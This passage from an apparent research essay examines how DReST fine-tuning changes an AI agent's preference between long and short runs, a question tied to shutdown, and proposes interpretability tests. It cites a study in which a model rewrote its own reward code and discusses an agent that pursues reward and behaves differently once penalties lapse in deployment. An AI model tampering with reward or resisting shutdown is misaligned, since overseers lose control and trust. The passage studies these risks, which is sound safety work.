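Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-2 medium, an early language model, to avoid toxic text (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The components that promoted toxic words hardly changed, but training shifted the network's activity so that they rarely switched on. The researchers brought the toxicity back by making a few of these components easier to switch on.

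These results transfer only partly to DReST. A trained model must still distinguish a memo scoring 10 from one scoring 8 when both come from long runs, so the ability to compare scores should survive under any of the three mechanisms. The important question is whether the network still uses that ability to compare a long run with a short one.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, developed a method that could help locate the change. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores a set of vectors for each token. These vectors form the KV cache, which the model uses when it writes. Loos and Eberle had an original model write its answer from the cache of a LoRA-tuned copy, and had the copy write from the original's cache. They did this for 12 trained behaviours in each of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

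Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the original model when it used the tuned model's cache. Broader dispositions also transferred to a large extent. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time. The original model gave them 4.8 per cent of the time when it used the tuned model's cache throughout, and never on its own. New skills, such as extracting records in a set format, generally did not transfer, because they required the tuned weights to be active while the model wrote.

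Choosing between lengths at random seems more like a disposition than a new skill. If so, the adapter may mainly change how the model represents the prompt, which would make changed value estimates more plausible than if it only adjusted the output. But Loos and Eberle's method locates a change by token, not by layer. They also found that dispositions depended heavily on the last token of the prompt. A model that answers immediately finishes reading and makes its choice at that token, so a change there could either equalise the value estimates or adjust the choice after they are formed.

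Evidence is mixed on which layers fine-tuning affects most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work that traces instruction-following mainly to a model's final layers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that safety training, unlike the other kinds of fine-tuning it covered, caused most of its disruption in earlier layers. The second paper used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, each usually with a recognisable meaning. It found that fine-tuning barely disturbed the overall geometry of the activity but substantially changed which features were active. A researcher who compared only the overall geometry of a DReST model's activity with that of its original might therefore wrongly conclude that little had changed.

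The wording of the training prompts could also matter. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) summarises research in which fine-tuning mostly changed which inputs activate an existing ability rather than overwriting it. The October training prompts used only four wording templates, and the test prompts had the same format. A model could have learned to mix when it recognises that format and might still favour long runs when the choice is worded differently.

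### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) explains how an agent can keep valuing long runs after thousands of updates that penalised it for repeating them. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than giving the agent a goal, and that the agent need not represent the reward at all.

At the start of training, Qwen3-8B rarely picked the short run, and when it did, the cause was often just an unlikely draw from lopsided probabilities. The model had no existing lack of preference between run lengths for the reward to strengthen. The update made the short answer more likely through whichever adapter weights could do that most easily. These might have been weights that change how the model values long runs, or weights near the output that don't. DReST rewards both changes equally as long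 as they produce the same choices.

By the same argument, an agent that doesn't care about reward has no reason to track the repeat discount or look for ways around it, which removes one worry about the method.

Other researchers expect capable agents to pursue reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022) that wherever human raters make mistakes, a model that understands its training can score higher by pursuing reward directly, so training would favour models that aim at reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a similar conclusion about agents that plan ahead and learn from experience what their reward depends on. Turner's argument is most convincing for simpler policy-gradient learners, which don't plan using a learned model of reward.

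The critics also have a little experimental evidence. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, and it altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. This shows that reward can train a general tendency to tamper, but not that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

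If a DReST agent came to pursue reward, it would mix between trajectory lengths only where it expected repeating a length to reduce its reward. It would have no reason to keep mixing in deployment, where repeated lengths are not penalized. None of the language-model results so far suggest this motive, but the experiments did not test for it, since no prompt indicated whether the penalty still applied.

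### Tests that would separate the mechanisms

Checking the critic's value estimates is the easiest test of the gridworld agents and probably the least informative. Once an agent mixes the two trajectory lengths, an accurate critic should value them about equally whichever account is right. Stable-Baselines3 also gives the critic and the policy separate hidden layers by default, so equal estimates from the critic would be little evidence of what the policy computes.

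Researchers could compare an original language model with its DReST version layer by layer. The table shows the likely results for an immediate answer, or for the final line of an answer that follows reasoning.

| Test | Equalised estimates | Early random draw | Late adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read which length the middle layers favour | Neither | The length that the reasoning settled on | Long |
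| Switch off the adapter in the last layers only | Still mixes | Still follows the reasoning | Returns to long |
| Put the original model's activity back into the middle layers | Returns to long | Works only before the reasoning settles on a length | Little effect if the late rule ignores the comparison |
| Retrain one copy towards long and another towards short | Similar speeds | Depends on what sets the odds of the draw | Long returns faster |

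To measure preferences in the middle layers, researchers would train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that takes the network's activity as input. The probe should estimate the value the network assigns to continuing, not just recover the scores and lengths printed in the prompt, so its training prompts would need to include many in which the short run offers the higher score. A successful probe would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

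Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, could often detect shutdown scenarios from a small model's internal activity, but could rarely change the model's answer by altering that activity. Davaripour gave the model, which had no DReST training, simulated choices between accepting shutdown and continuing to run. A classifier that read the internal activity found 75 per cent of the shutdown scenarios in a held-out set, and 90 per cent of the scenarios it flagged did involve shutdown. Davaripour then pushed the activity at one layer in a direction calculated to favour accepting shutdown. This changed the answer from continuing to accepting in only two of 192 held-out scenarios, and in each of those under only one of the two option orders.

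If a similar push failed to change a DReST model's choice, researchers could not conclude that a late rule was blocking it, because the direction or layer might be wrong. They would first need to show that the same push changes the original model's choice between lengths. Switching off parts of the adapter also needs a control, since its layers were trained to work together. A return to long runs after switching off late layers would be stronger evidence of a late rule if switching off the same number of early layers did not have the same effect.

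A model that quickly returns to long runs when retrained under the ordinary reward does not necessarily have a buried preference for them. The expected policy-gradient step is proportional to p(1−p), which is about 50 times as large at even odds as at 0.995. A mixing model would therefore move back towards long runs much faster than it originally moved away from them, even if no trace of the old preference remained.

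Retraining two copies avoids this problem. Both would start out choosing long and short runs equally often, then one would earn a fixed reward for choosing long runs and the other the same reward for choosing short ones. In the simple one-parameter learner, both copies would change at the same speed. If the language model copy rewarded for long runs changed much faster than the other, that would suggest that the old ranking was still there. The evidence would be stronger if retraining on questions about coins also brought back the preference for long runs in office tasks.

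None of this needs much computing power at the scale of the April experiments. Cullen and colleagues trained their gridworld agents on laptops in 8 to 27 hours and Llama-3.2-3B on a single graphics card in 5 to 9 hours. They have published the code.
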